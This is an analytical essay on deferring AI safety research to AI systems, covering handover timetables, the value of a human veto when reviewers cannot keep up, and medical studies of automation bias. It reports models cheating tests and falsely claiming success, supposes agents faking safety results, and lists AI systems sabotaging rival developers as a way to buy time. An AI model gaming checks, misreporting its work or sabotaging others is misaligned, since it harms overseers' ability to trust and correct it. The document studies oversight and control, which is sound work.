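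A stronger model than A would finish the safety work sooner, but it may save little time overall because people must still prepare for a safe handover. Suppose the preparation takes four months and the work after it would take people 20 months. If A works 20 times as fast as people, it finishes in one month, for a total of five. A model working 500 times as fast needs little more than a day, for a total of just over four months. Greenblatt adds that A could later decide to defer to a faster model, after studying the question far longer than people could. His argument is weaker if much more work remains. If the work would take people 200 months, A would need ten, and the developer has only a six-month lead.

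The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a very rough draft of a plan that sets a timetable for this preference. Greenblatt co-wrote the draft, which is for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. The company would keep scaling until its models had the minimum general ability needed for a handover. It would then pause, use most of its lead to make those models trustworthy and develop particular skills they lacked, and hand over with some time to spare. It might pause earlier if it couldn't control the models or had an unusually large lead.

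The minimum capability AI systems need to make strategic decisions may be dangerously high. Greenblatt thinks they could probably make these decisions without learning from limited experience as efficiently as top experts do, but he isn't confident. If they did need to learn that efficiently, they might quickly become superhuman, because they could learn from far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. The company might then have no model that was both weak enough for people to understand and capable enough to be given the decisions.

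Greenblatt isn't very worried that top human experts disagree about AI safety. He thinks AI with the judgement of any of several well-known researchers would probably be good enough, even though those researchers disagree a great deal with one another. A worse choice of research direction might make the work several times slower, but experiments could settle many of the disagreements. He also points out that leaving the work to human researchers has the same problem.

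### The basin of good deference and the time it costs

Greenblatt builds on the idea of a basin of corrigibility. He says an AI is in a "basin of good deference" if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors more so, without causing a catastrophe along the way. This requires more than corrigibility, because a perfectly obedient AI with poor judgement might still build a dangerous successor by mistake, or scale up before its alignment methods were ready.

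Keeping models in the basin takes work beyond making them more capable. Greenblatt calls the ratio of this extra work to the capability work the "deference-goodness tax". If the capability work for B takes a month and keeping B in the basin takes another month and a half, the tax is 150%. It could be close to zero if people had already found alignment methods that kept working as models improved, or it could be 1,000% or more. A developer can reduce the tax by accepting more risk.

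The total tax determines how much lead time the AI systems need, but they could also gain time by negotiating with rivals, pressing governments for new policies or sabotaging foreign competitors. They could also share better safety methods to make other developers less dangerous.

Suppose the fictional developer spends four months of its six-month lead preparing A and hands over with two months left. Each new model takes a month of capability work. The rival advances at the same pace, so only the extra safety work shortens the lead. Any extra time the AI gains becomes available at the end of each step.

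| Step | Tax | Extra safety work | Lead at the start | Lead after the safety work | Time bought | Lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A builds B | 150% | 1.5 months | 2 months | 0.5 months | 1 month | 1.5 months |
| B builds C | 100% | 1 month | 1.5 months | 0.5 months | 1 month | 1.5 months |
| C builds D | 50% | 0.5 months | 1.5 months | 1 month | 0.5 months | 1.5 months |

The safety work takes three months in total, a month longer than the lead at the handover, but the AI systems never run out of time because they gain enough at each step. If they gained none, half a month of the lead would remain after the work on B, and the rival would catch up halfway through the safety work on C. They also have to gain time before the lead runs out. If the safety work on B took two and a half months, the lead would be gone before A had gained any time, however much it might have gained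 later.

The tax falls in this example because Greenblatt expects it to become small eventually. He thinks safety research benefits more from extra thinking, and less from extra computing power, than capability research does, so safety work should get relatively easier as AI makes thinking abundant. But he also warns that safety might remain hard to advance, and that the AI systems might not know how much safety work was enough. With half a month left, B might have to choose, without knowing the real tax, between training C early and letting the rival overtake it.

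Greenblatt thinks that the AI systems, if given a good start, would have a "pretty high chance (>90%?)" of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. At 50 times human speed, a month would give each copy about four years of working time.

The question mark is his, and the estimate applies only after a good start. Most of his post assumes that the developer has already dealt with scheming and anything else that would make its tests badly misleading. He thinks scheming probably accounts for most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months of lead, and the 90% leaves it out. If the leaders put the chance of a good start at 60% and expected to fail without one, their overall chance of success would be about 54%.

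Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, was the second most accurate AI forecaster among 413 entries in 2025, according to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. But there is no record of past handovers for him to base this forecast on.

### What people would still decide

Even under full deference, Greenblatt wants the AI systems to remain corrigible to a group of people or an institution that people ultimately run, such as part of the US government. That group could give orders, shut the systems down and change the specification, the document that sets out how they should behave. The systems would have to be honest with the group, avoid manipulating it and prevent other AI systems, including their own successors, from manipulating it.

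In the running example, the people in charge could therefore still order A to stop work on B. They would no longer approve each step, and A would normally decide whether to scale, under a broad instruction to manage the risks. Greenblatt also considers having humans make the very highest-level strategic decisions, with advice from AI.

People would also decide long-run questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth and what to do with the resources of space. Greenblatt wants AI to get people safely through the dangerous period and keep their options open. He thinks an AI that pursued good outcomes directly, without taking orders, would be substantially worse by default. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over more, giving most high-stakes decisions to morally reflective AI systems.

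Questions of value may be hard to separate from the other questions AI would decide. Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that lobbies a government while a rival AI, which it believes to be scheming, uses superhuman persuasion. Somebody has to decide how much persuasion the first AI may use in response. The AI systems might also have to decide whether to break a law if doing so would greatly reduce the risk of a takeover. Even an order not to manipulate people needs interpretation once an AI is much cleverer than the people it advises. Greenblatt would let the systems consult people on such questions, but in a fast-moving crisis they might have to act before anyone answered.

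The AI systems would also keep checking whether deference was working and bring people back in if that seemed better than the alternatives. Greenblatt wants some way to monitor this after the handover, but he doesn't think halting would always be safer. If people had only a few months to take over a project they no longer understood, he thinks the AI systems might be better at repairing it themselves.

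### How the plan could fail

Greenblatt accepts that the basin may not exist. In that case people could still use AI for other tasks, but they couldn't rely on it to make each later handover safe. They would need another approach, such as pausing for several decades of human research or emulating human minds. He finds it more plausible that the basin exists but is very hard to get into.

Handing over in a rush makes this worse. A developer could test A on a project a fifth as long as the one A would do after the handover. At 50 times human speed, even that project might amount to several years of human work, and people could need many months or years to judge it. Greenblatt expects the testing to be "a huge mess" if a company has to do everything in a few months, especially if capabilities are advancing at the same time. He thinks rushed deference poses huge risks and more time for safety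 work would be far better.

The AI Futures Project would rather see the scenario in *AI 2040*, which the roadmap supplements. There, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The timetable for a company with a lead of at most twelve months is for a much worse situation. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* warns that even if a responsible company followed this timetable, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome. The roadmap also considers having the leading company stop scaling, put everything into safety and let its rivals overtake it. According to the roadmap, company leaders probably wouldn't agree to this, though it may look like the obviously right choice in hindsight.

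Company politics could also defeat a technically sound plan. Greenblatt notes that deferring to AI sounds more frightening than training a stronger model, so a company might deny that it was deferring, which would let it avoid the question of whether its AI was aligned well enough. It would still rely on AI wherever that was profitable, and so take on most of the danger, but neglect the less profitable work needed to make deference safe.

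A company might also dislike what a wise and honest AI told it. If the company had been reckless, the AI would probably say so, at least to the staff. That would give the company a reason to train the AI to keep quiet, or to avoid building a model with such good judgement.

The leaders might also refuse to slow down when A advised it, either because they suspected A of being too cautious or because they accepted more risk than A would. Greenblatt imagines leaders who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance of an AI takeover, than a 20% chance of building it with no risk of takeover. If such leaders ordered A to proceed as fast as possible, a corrigible A would obey. That obedience protects people if an AI has bad aims, but in this case it would lose much of the benefit of A's better judgement.

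The roadmap predicts that companies will probably act less sensibly than it recommends, scaling too quickly and putting off a deliberate handover for too long because they want to keep people involved. It says the handover will then happen without anyone choosing it, as the people in charge become too slow to keep track of what their AI systems are doing.

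## What a human veto is worth when people cannot follow the work

Clymer describes how a researcher's authority can become empty without anyone taking it away. The researcher's agents complete 10,000 research tasks a day, each of which would take a person four hours, so in an eight-hour day she has less than three seconds for each task. The company still can't deploy anything until she presses a button, but she can't keep up with the work she is approving, and Clymer calls her a rubber stamp. She wouldn't know if the agents were faking safety results or breaking into the research computers.

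The fictional developer's 100 reviewers have 800 hours a day to cover 40,000 hours' worth of work, which leaves 4.8 minutes for each four-hour task. To spend an hour on every task, the company would need 1,250 reviewers, or 2,500 if A's output doubled.

Clymer would say that a company has passed the buck once oversight becomes this ineffective, even if people still approve every deployment. He doesn't expect this to happen on a particular day, because people's influence declines gradually. At first, the company relies mainly on people to notice and correct problems. Once it no longer expects them to notice, it relies mainly on something else, such as A's good behaviour or automatic monitors.

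According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), human review works only if reviewers have usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, and the power to change what happens. The developer's leaders have that power, since B stays untrained if they refuse, but they are short of time and usable evidence. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, add that overseers must understand a system well enough to detect its failures. Otherwise, their approval may give an automated process only the appearance of human oversight.

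The company may not notice that its review has stopped working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents outpacing the people who oversee them, and warns that this can happen long before any particular failure gets through. If the leaders approve 60 days of A's work and nothing goes wrong, they may conclude that their reviewers are doing a good job. But they would have the same record if nobody had read anything and A had made no serious mistakes.

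### Putting a value on the veto

A simple formula shows how much depends on what the reviewers can see. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose A proposes a step, such as training B, and let:

- p be the chance that the step is unsafe
- d be the chance that people veto it if it is unsafe
- f be the chance that people veto it if it is safe
- L be the loss from an unsafe step
- C be the cost of a needless stop.

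Compared with letting every step go ahead, the veto is worth:

value = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·C

The first term is the average loss that people prevent, and the second is what they waste by stopping safe work. If p = 0.1, L = 100 and C = 5, the value is 10d − 4.5f.

| How people use the veto | d | f | Value | Chance that an approved step is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never stop anything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
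| They stop everything | 1 | 1 | 5.5 | No step goes ahead |
| They toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 10% |
| They review with good information | 0.8 | 0.1 | 7.55 | 2.4% |
| Polished errors mislead them | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10.5% |

Informed review is the best of these options, but it beats refusing everything by only about two points. With these numbers, refusing a step loses little and an unsafe step does great harm, so even refusing everything does a lot of good. Informed reviewers improve on that by letting most of the safe steps through.

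Reviewers who can't tell safe steps from unsafe ones stop the same share of each (d = f), as the coin does. Their veto is worth 5.5 times the share of steps they stop, so they would do better to stop everything. If the harm from a needless stop were 20 instead of 5, stopping everything would be worth −8, and they would do better to stop nothing. Whatever the harms are, these reviewers can never do better than the better of stopping everything and stopping nothing.

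The misled reviewers do even worse than chance, because they stop one safe step in ten but only one unsafe step in twenty. That could happen if honest researchers disclosed unresolved problems while flawed research looked finished. Their veto is worth almost nothing when a needless stop counts as a loss of 5. When it counts as a loss of 20, the veto is worth −1.3, so the company would be better off without it.

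Approval by informed reviewers is also evidence that the step is safe, lowering the risk from 10% before review to 2.4% after approval. If polished errors have misled the reviewers, the risk after approval is 10.5%, slightly higher than before review. Leaders who mistake misled reviewers for informed ones will underestimate the risk by a factor of more than four, and they may approve a plan they would have rejected had they known the review was not useful. The formula leaves out this harm because it treats p as fixed. It also assumes that a refusal prevents the loss, though refusing doesn't give the company a safer plan.

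The formula can also account for reviewers' limited time. If informed reviewers properly check 8% of steps and let the rest through, their veto is worth 8% of 7.55, or about 0.6 per step. Glancing at every step instead might be worth more or less, depending on what a person can detect in 4.8 minutes.

### How an AI without hidden aims could mislead its reviewers

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even an AI that isn't scheming could produce flawed work that looks better than sound work. They fear that a safety assessment could survive extensive human checks and strongly indicate that the next model is safe, yet be catastrophically wrong.

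Bowkis and colleagues start with the kind of work an assessment requires. Some research tasks are crisp, with a clear test of success, such as proving a theorem. Others are fuzzy, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a bus in a picture, even if they would struggle to define one. The difficult cases are "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their example is nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it.

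One such task is to judge what a substitute test shows about real danger. Suppose researchers train small models to deceive, and an honesty test catches all of them. Somebody has to judge whether the test would also catch B, which might learn to deceive in a different way. If B would pass whether or not it was safe, reviewers can't use the result to tell whether it is safe. A veto based on that test alone would have d equal to f, even if people read every line of the report.

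Another is to combine evidence when the pieces depend on one another. Suppose the leaders start with a 10% chance that B would be a schemer, and A's agents produce ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if B is not a schemer. If the papers are independent, the odds of scheming fall from 1:9 to 1:9,216, a probability of about 0.01%. But if the papers all rest on one doubtful assumption about how models acquire their aims, they might be worth little more than a single paper, which would leave odds of 1:18, or about 5.3%. Leaders who had promised to refuse above 2% would approve B in the first case and refuse in the second. If they mistake dependent papers for independent ones, they underestimate the risk, so d falls even though the true risk p is unchanged.

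This mistake can happen even if none of the ten papers contains an error. The dependence can be hard to find, because a group of papers may share a weakness that doesn't show up when a reviewer compares them two at a time. It can also appear suddenly. If B learned to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't would fail at once.

Scientists usually recover from bad judgement by building on an idea until it fails. Physicists, for example, abandoned the aether after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. But a developer that relies on an overoptimistic assessment may learn of the mistake only after it has deployed a misaligned model. This makes L in the formula very large. For the same reason, the developer can't safely judge its reviewers by waiting to see which of their approvals end badly.

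#### Five reasons AI errors may be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human safety researchers make these mistakes too, but give five reasons to expect that mistakes in AI research will be harder to find.

| Reason | How it might happen with B | Effect on the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation pressure | Training removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss | d falls, possibly below f |
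| Alien mistakes | An agent calls a file "scheming_test.py", and the name tells a trial model that this is a test | d falls, because reviewers look for the mistakes people make |
| More correlated research | Several copies of A repeat an experiment and make the same mistake | People underestimate p, so d falls |
| Research volume | The assessment cites thousands of results | d falls, because reviewers hurry and miss dependencies |
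| Arguments people can't evaluate | A's argument that B is safe uses concepts no person understands | d and f become equal |

Optimisation pressure matters most for the misled reviewer, because it could push d below f. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's authors, described a similar effect in Go to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. If developers train a Go program only to beat one weak opponent, it learns moves that exploit that opponent's mistakes and then loses badly to a strong player. When people reward A for research that convinces them, they are in the position of the weak opponent, and A can get better at convincing them without getting better at research.

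The quality of an argument also becomes weaker evidence that its conclusion is true. Carlsmith gives the example of a police investigator who believes Bob's alibi partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a detailed, consistent story. A superintelligent Bob could, so the same story would prove much less. Similarly, careful writing suggests that a human author is careful, but A can write carefully about a badly designed experiment.

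There is good evidence that models produce misleading work when a task is too hard for them. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These figures don't show that people miss such errors, since someone had to detect the cheating to count it. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, but predict that this will change as the work gets harder to verify. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people already can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise the agents as they work. At 10,000 tasks a day, the developer has even less time to supervise agents than to review their outputs.

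#### Could people simply trust the research less?

One commenter on the paper thinks it exaggerates the danger of false confidence, because people will know that AI research contains errors, even if they can't tell where, and will give it less weight. A company with millions of AI-written papers might change its mind only as much as it would after reading thousands of human ones. The commenter expects the main result to be a great loss of useful research, with decision-makers staying close to what they believed before.

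Such caution would help, but it wouldn't make the reviewers informed. If they distrust all of A's results equally, they will refuse more unsafe steps but also more safe ones, so d and f will both rise. In the illustration, this moves the veto's value from 0.05 towards 5.5, the value of stopping everything. The leaders would also have to stay cautious through months of favourable results while their rival caught up. And if they already believed that B was safe, discounting A's evidence wouldn't change their minds.

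Another commenter, who works on testing machines such as robots, thinks people can supervise more of the work than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Engineers can measure whether they have tested a system in all the situations they know matter, and they can turn each failure they find into a routine check. The hardest part would then be behaviour that changes because the system is under test. This seems right for many ordinary faults, and it would free reviewers' limited time for other work. But the commenter agrees that measuring coverage doesn't solve the problem of combining correlated evidence, or show whether a test is relevant to alignment.

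### From assembling the evidence to judging the result

How much these problems weaken the veto depends on how far automation has gone. In the early stage that Bowkis and colleagues describe, agents improve scores, build test environments and monitor other models. People set the targets, assemble the safety assessment and make most of the important judgements, such as whether a method has improved alignment or only the score, and whether the experiments cover enough situations. Anthropic's studies of automated researchers, in which people chose the problems and the measures, fit this stage.

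Even then, A makes some judgements within tasks that seem clearly defined. If the developer asks it to search for bad behaviour in a trial model, A must decide which behaviour to look for, how to build a realistic situation, how to interpret what the trial model does and what to report. Reviewers may later rely on these choices without knowing that anyone made them.

In the late stage, agents invent new lines of research and new ways to measure success, and increasingly write the assessments. These may look familiar at first but gradually come to use concepts and structures that people don't recognise. People still steer at a high level and allocate resources, like a funding body that judges what its grants have produced.

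Letting agents define the measures is especially risky. If an agent invents a flawed measure of honesty, every later project that tries to improve the score will inherit the flaw. Their results may agree and show steady progress, and a reviewer who checks each project against that measure will find nothing wrong.

The leaders might sign the same form and have the same power to refuse in both stages. In the early stage, they could ask the staff who prepared the assessment why they believed it. By the late stage, those staff might know little more about B than the leaders did.

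### Research that people can check in pieces

Clymer's main remedy is to have AI systems organise their research so that people can check any part of it without reading the rest. Each claim should come with its evidence and assumptions, stated clearly enough for a reviewer to judge whether the claim follows from them. Other documents justify the assumptions in the same way. Similarly, a reviewer can check a program by assuming that the programs it depends on work, and leave those to be checked separately.

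Reviewers start with the main argument that B is safe and decide whether it would be convincing if its assumptions were true. They then choose some of those assumptions to examine further. They might ask whether the agents considered a particular objection or ran a particular experiment, and an AI would show them the relevant records. The developer would log everything the agents did and keep the logs on an isolated computer that few people could access.

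Suppose the conclusion about B rests on ten claims, each of those on ten more, and each of those on another ten. Reviewers then have 111 inferences to check in the upper levels, and 800 hours of review allows about seven hours for each. Below these are 1,000 basic claims, which together summarise the 600,000 tasks A's agents completed in 60 days. Reviewers still have to sample the basic claims, but spending their first day on the arguments most likely to affect the scaling decision is a much better use of their time than giving every task 4.8 minutes.

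Checking each inference separately doesn't establish how reliable the whole argument is. If reviewers are 99% sure of each of the 111 inferences and any errors are independent, the chance that all of them are sound is 0.99^111, or about 33%. If the errors tend to occur together, the chance could be close to 99%. The conclusion can still be true if one inference is bad, but reviewers need to know how their doubts are related, and they can't learn that from separate checks. The method is also better at exposing false claims than missing ones, since an experiment that nobody ran doesn't appear anywhere in the structure.

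Clymer thinks much research can take this form because the existing safety literature seems fairly easy to check in pieces, though he allows that some large projects may not fit. Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing the reading in another way, through "compactification". An agent would periodically produce a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. To score them, the developer would test whether a separate agent could predict the original research's conclusions from the new studies alone. These studies would be much easier for people to read and would leave fewer dependencies to untangle. But they could score perfectly by reproducing the conclusions of research that was wrong.

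#### Proofs

Mathematical proofs are the most checkable form of research. Irving has since left the AI Security Institute to co-found Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to automate theoretical work on alignment. It argues that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" when people need to decide which automated research is promising. If a computer can verify a proof, reviewers don't have to follow every line and can concentrate on what the theorem assumes and whether it helps them understand B.

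That is still a difficult judgement. Resolution expects its theories to be so simplified that even a formal proof would leave some doubt, which experiments could reduce. It doesn't aim to prove that neural networks such as A and B will be safe. Somebody also has to choose which theorems are worth proving, and Resolution thinks models are still worse at this than the best human researchers. It isn't confident that automated alignment research will succeed in time, even if the models don't scheme.

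### AI help for the reviewers

The developer could also have AI systems choose what people read. In the earlier example, reviewers who checked 800 tasks at random found about eight of the day's 100 harmful mistakes. If an AI helper picks 800 tasks that include 90 of the mistakes, the reviewers will find all 90. But if the helper is a copy of A and shares the blind spots behind 70 of the mistakes, they will find at most 30, apart from any of the 70 it includes by chance.

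*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output, describes a dilemma over who should judge an AI's work. If people hand the judgement to AI, it may contain the kind of error they wanted to catch, but if they keep it, they use up the review time they were trying to save. An AI reviewer from another developer might share fewer blind spots with the AI that did the work, though its training may still have taught it to please similar human judges.

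More elaborate methods break a hard question into easier ones or have two AI systems argue before a human judge. A debate can save the judge a lot of reading, because the debaters may narrow a long dispute to a single claim. This works only if the honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument.

Experiments with people revealed a serious problem with that assumption. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Beth Barnes, whom he had hired at OpenAI, asked people to debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but one remained. A dishonest debater could win with a complicated argument that sounded right but contained a mistake neither debater could locate. If the honest debater said there must be a mistake, the dishonest one could challenge them to point to it. Irving said that researchers still had no good solution and that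 any method of using AI to supervise stronger AI might face the same problem.

In such a debate, the leaders could hear a polished argument for training B while an honest critic could say only that something seemed wrong. AI debates in 2026 were also too short to show much about how more capable debaters would behave. Irving said in June that accuracy started to fall after a few exchanges, whereas human debaters can continue for hours.

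Dividing a safety assessment into smaller questions brings the other problems back. Experts could still disagree about a smaller question, such as how relevant a particular experiment is to B. Bowkis and colleagues think the division is useful as long as people judge the smaller questions better than the original one. But the answers are probabilities that depend on one another, and no existing method combines them satisfactorily. AI help could therefore raise d for mistakes in individual results without raising it much for a mistaken overall judgement.

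### Relying on A to generalise

The developer could try to improve A's research instead of the reviewers, by training A on tasks that people can grade and relying on good performance to carry over to tasks they can't. For example, A might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would then be good at designing new ones. Bowkis and colleagues consider this plausible because both tasks may require an understanding of why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, A may learn only to predict their results. To find out whether the training worked, people would have to judge the new tests, which they couldn't do in the first place.

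Irving's experience has made him wary of assuming that good behaviour will carry over. He told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answered factual questions without making racist remarks. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it would write horribly racist poems. The interviewer suggested more capable models would generalise better, and Irving agreed that they might. But he thought developers were relying on this too much, because none of their evidence came from models beyond human level.

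Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. Researchers could learn enough about generalisation to predict when it will work, or get better at judging the difficult tasks directly. Like Carlsmith, Bowkis and colleagues would test such methods on questions with known answers.

If the training does work, A's assessments will be more accurate, and p may fall because A will propose fewer unsafe steps. But the reviewers will understand no more than before, so d won't rise, and the veto would be worth less even though the company would be safer.

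### Slowing the work or testing the reviewers

The developer could restore proper review by producing less. *Flow-by-Flow* recommends limiting the material that enters review to what people can handle. At an hour per task, A's agents would have to stop after 800 tasks a day, and the developer would lose 92% of its research while the rival carried on. Less drastically, the developer could let the agents keep working but count only checked results in the safety assessment. After 60 days, the assessment could draw on 48,000 of 600,000 tasks. Somebody would have to choose those 48,000, and if A chose them, people would be trusting its judgement about which evidence mattered most.

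The company needs a way to find out whether its reviewers can tell safe from unsafe work. Manheim and Homewood think that a company that puts a person in the loop should have to show that this works as intended. One way to test it is to plant mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post, describes a similar proposal to give safety researchers faulty AI work without telling them what is wrong with it. Its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form, though a similar one might.

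A small test wouldn't reliably show whether reviewers catch enough errors. With the original numbers and f = 0.1, they must catch about 60% of unsafe steps for their veto to be worth more than stopping everything. If they found 16 of 20 planted errors, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. They might catch even fewer of A's own mistakes, because people can only plant errors they have thought of, while A's training may have left mainly errors that people overlook.

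How good the reviewers must be also depends on how much is lost by delay. If a needless stop is a loss of 20, stopping everything is no longer worthwhile, and the same reviewers need to catch only 18% of unsafe steps to be better than no veto. If the loss is 1, they need to catch about 92% to be better than a blanket refusal. A developer that loses little by waiting should therefore let reviewers' approval replace waiting only if the reviewers are very good.

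## What experiments show about people checking machine judgements

Companies train new frontier models too rarely for anyone to run a controlled experiment on the scaling decision. Much of the closest evidence comes from medicine, where doctors check an AI's reading of a scan and researchers already know the right answer. These experiments can measure how often people catch a real danger (detection) and how often they object to something harmless (false alarms), which together determine how useful a veto is. A radiologist who overlooks a cancer because the AI didn't flag it is in much the same position as a leader who approves Model B because Model A found nothing wrong.

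### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors choose the next step in care. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

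| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got over half of the misleading cases wrong. They averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The size of the effect is less certain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns that the figures don't carry over directly to practice because the AI was simulated. Every image also came with a suggestion, so the study can't show how well the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms alone.

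Wrong ratings can be too high or too low. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, so their errors included many false alarms. A smaller study, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, measured the two kinds of error separately. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers interpreted 60 cases without help, then used a commercial AI tool six weeks later. In the 14 cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. In the earlier illustrative veto example, reviewers had to catch about 60% of unsafe steps to do better than stopping everything. A fall of this size would take them from above that threshold to well below it.

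The AI's false alarms did not make readers less accurate. In the 14 healthy cases it wrongly flagged, readers correctly cleared 39% with its help and 21% without it. Eye-tracking showed that they searched the images slightly less when the AI had missed a cancer. Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the study used one company's software and that the readers knew mammography well but had little experience working with AI.

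An AI's false alarms may sway less experienced readers more. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of readings in which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while among very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. These small studies suggest that experience protects people better against an AI's false alarms than against its omissions. That is unfortunate for a company deciding whether to train B, because an overlooked danger could do far more harm than an unnecessary delay.

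Warning people about AI errors doesn't seem to be enough to stop those errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% chose to do so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Because all the doctors had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, but the errors still lowered their scores.

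People may also read the evidence correctly and still follow the AI's advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee doctors saw wrong AI estimates of breast-cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they put the image in the right category, they changed their plan for the patient to follow the AI. They chose the wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations. A reviewer at the fictional developer could similarly find a real weakness in A's assessment and still recommend training B because A recommends it.

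The developer can't infer much about its own leaders from the exact percentages. The leaders would spend days or weeks assessing B, whereas the mammography readers spent about half a minute on each case. Dratsch has suggested that people are less prone to automation bias if they feel accountable for their decisions, and the leaders would have reason to feel accountable. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI as its output gets harder to verify, and that explanations don't reliably prevent this. A safety assessment of B would be much harder to verify than a mammogram. The doctors who missed 61% of the cancers could find most of them unaided, but the developer's reviewers might not be able to find B's hidden aims under any conditions.

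### Whether a person and an AI do better together

Being misled sometimes would matter less if people and AI corrected each other's mistakes often enough. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments to find out whether a person working with an AI does better than whichever of the two is better alone. They measured this with Hedges' g, which is roughly

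g = (average score of the pair − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation of the scores

with a small correction for experiments that have few participants. A positive g means that the pair did better. The average was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. If the scores on some test had a standard deviation of ten points, the pair would therefore score 2.3 points less than the better of the two.

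People and the AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The second case is the relevant one for plans to hand over safety research, because the developer would rely on A mainly for work that A does better than its staff.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, covers generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier analysis. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the pair again did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35), so improvements in AI have apparently not made people better at judging when to rely on it.

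*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial showing that a doctor working with a language model can do worse than the model alone, even without following bad advice. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors diagnosed up to six written cases each, some with the model and some with only the usual reference material. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors.

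People can both accept wrong advice and reject right advice because they can't tell the two apart. Suppose an AI judges correctly 90% of the time whether a research step is safe, and reviewers reverse a fifth of its judgements without knowing which are mistaken. The final judgement is then right only 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. Reviewers would improve on the AI's accuracy only if they were right more than half the time when they overruled it.

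But accuracy isn't the best measure of a veto, because it counts both kinds of mistake equally. Suppose A approves 100 steps, ten of them unsafe, and reviewers stop five of the unsafe steps and 15 safe ones. The number of wrong decisions rises from ten to 20, because five unsafe steps are still approved and 15 safe ones are stopped. The reviewers have made the pair less accurate than A alone, but they have also halved the number of unsafe steps that go ahead. If an unsafe step could be catastrophic and a stopped one means a week's delay, the company should keep the reviewers.

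The two meta-analyses can't show whether that happens in practice, because they put outcomes as different as speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale, and their averages don't separate missed dangers from false alarms. They are good evidence against assuming that a human reviewer improves the accuracy of an AI that is already better than the reviewer, but much weaker evidence against keeping a human veto. Results also varied widely between experiments. In *AutoAnalysis*, about 94% of the variation in how human-AI pairs compared with the better of the two working alone came from real differences between experiments rather than chance.

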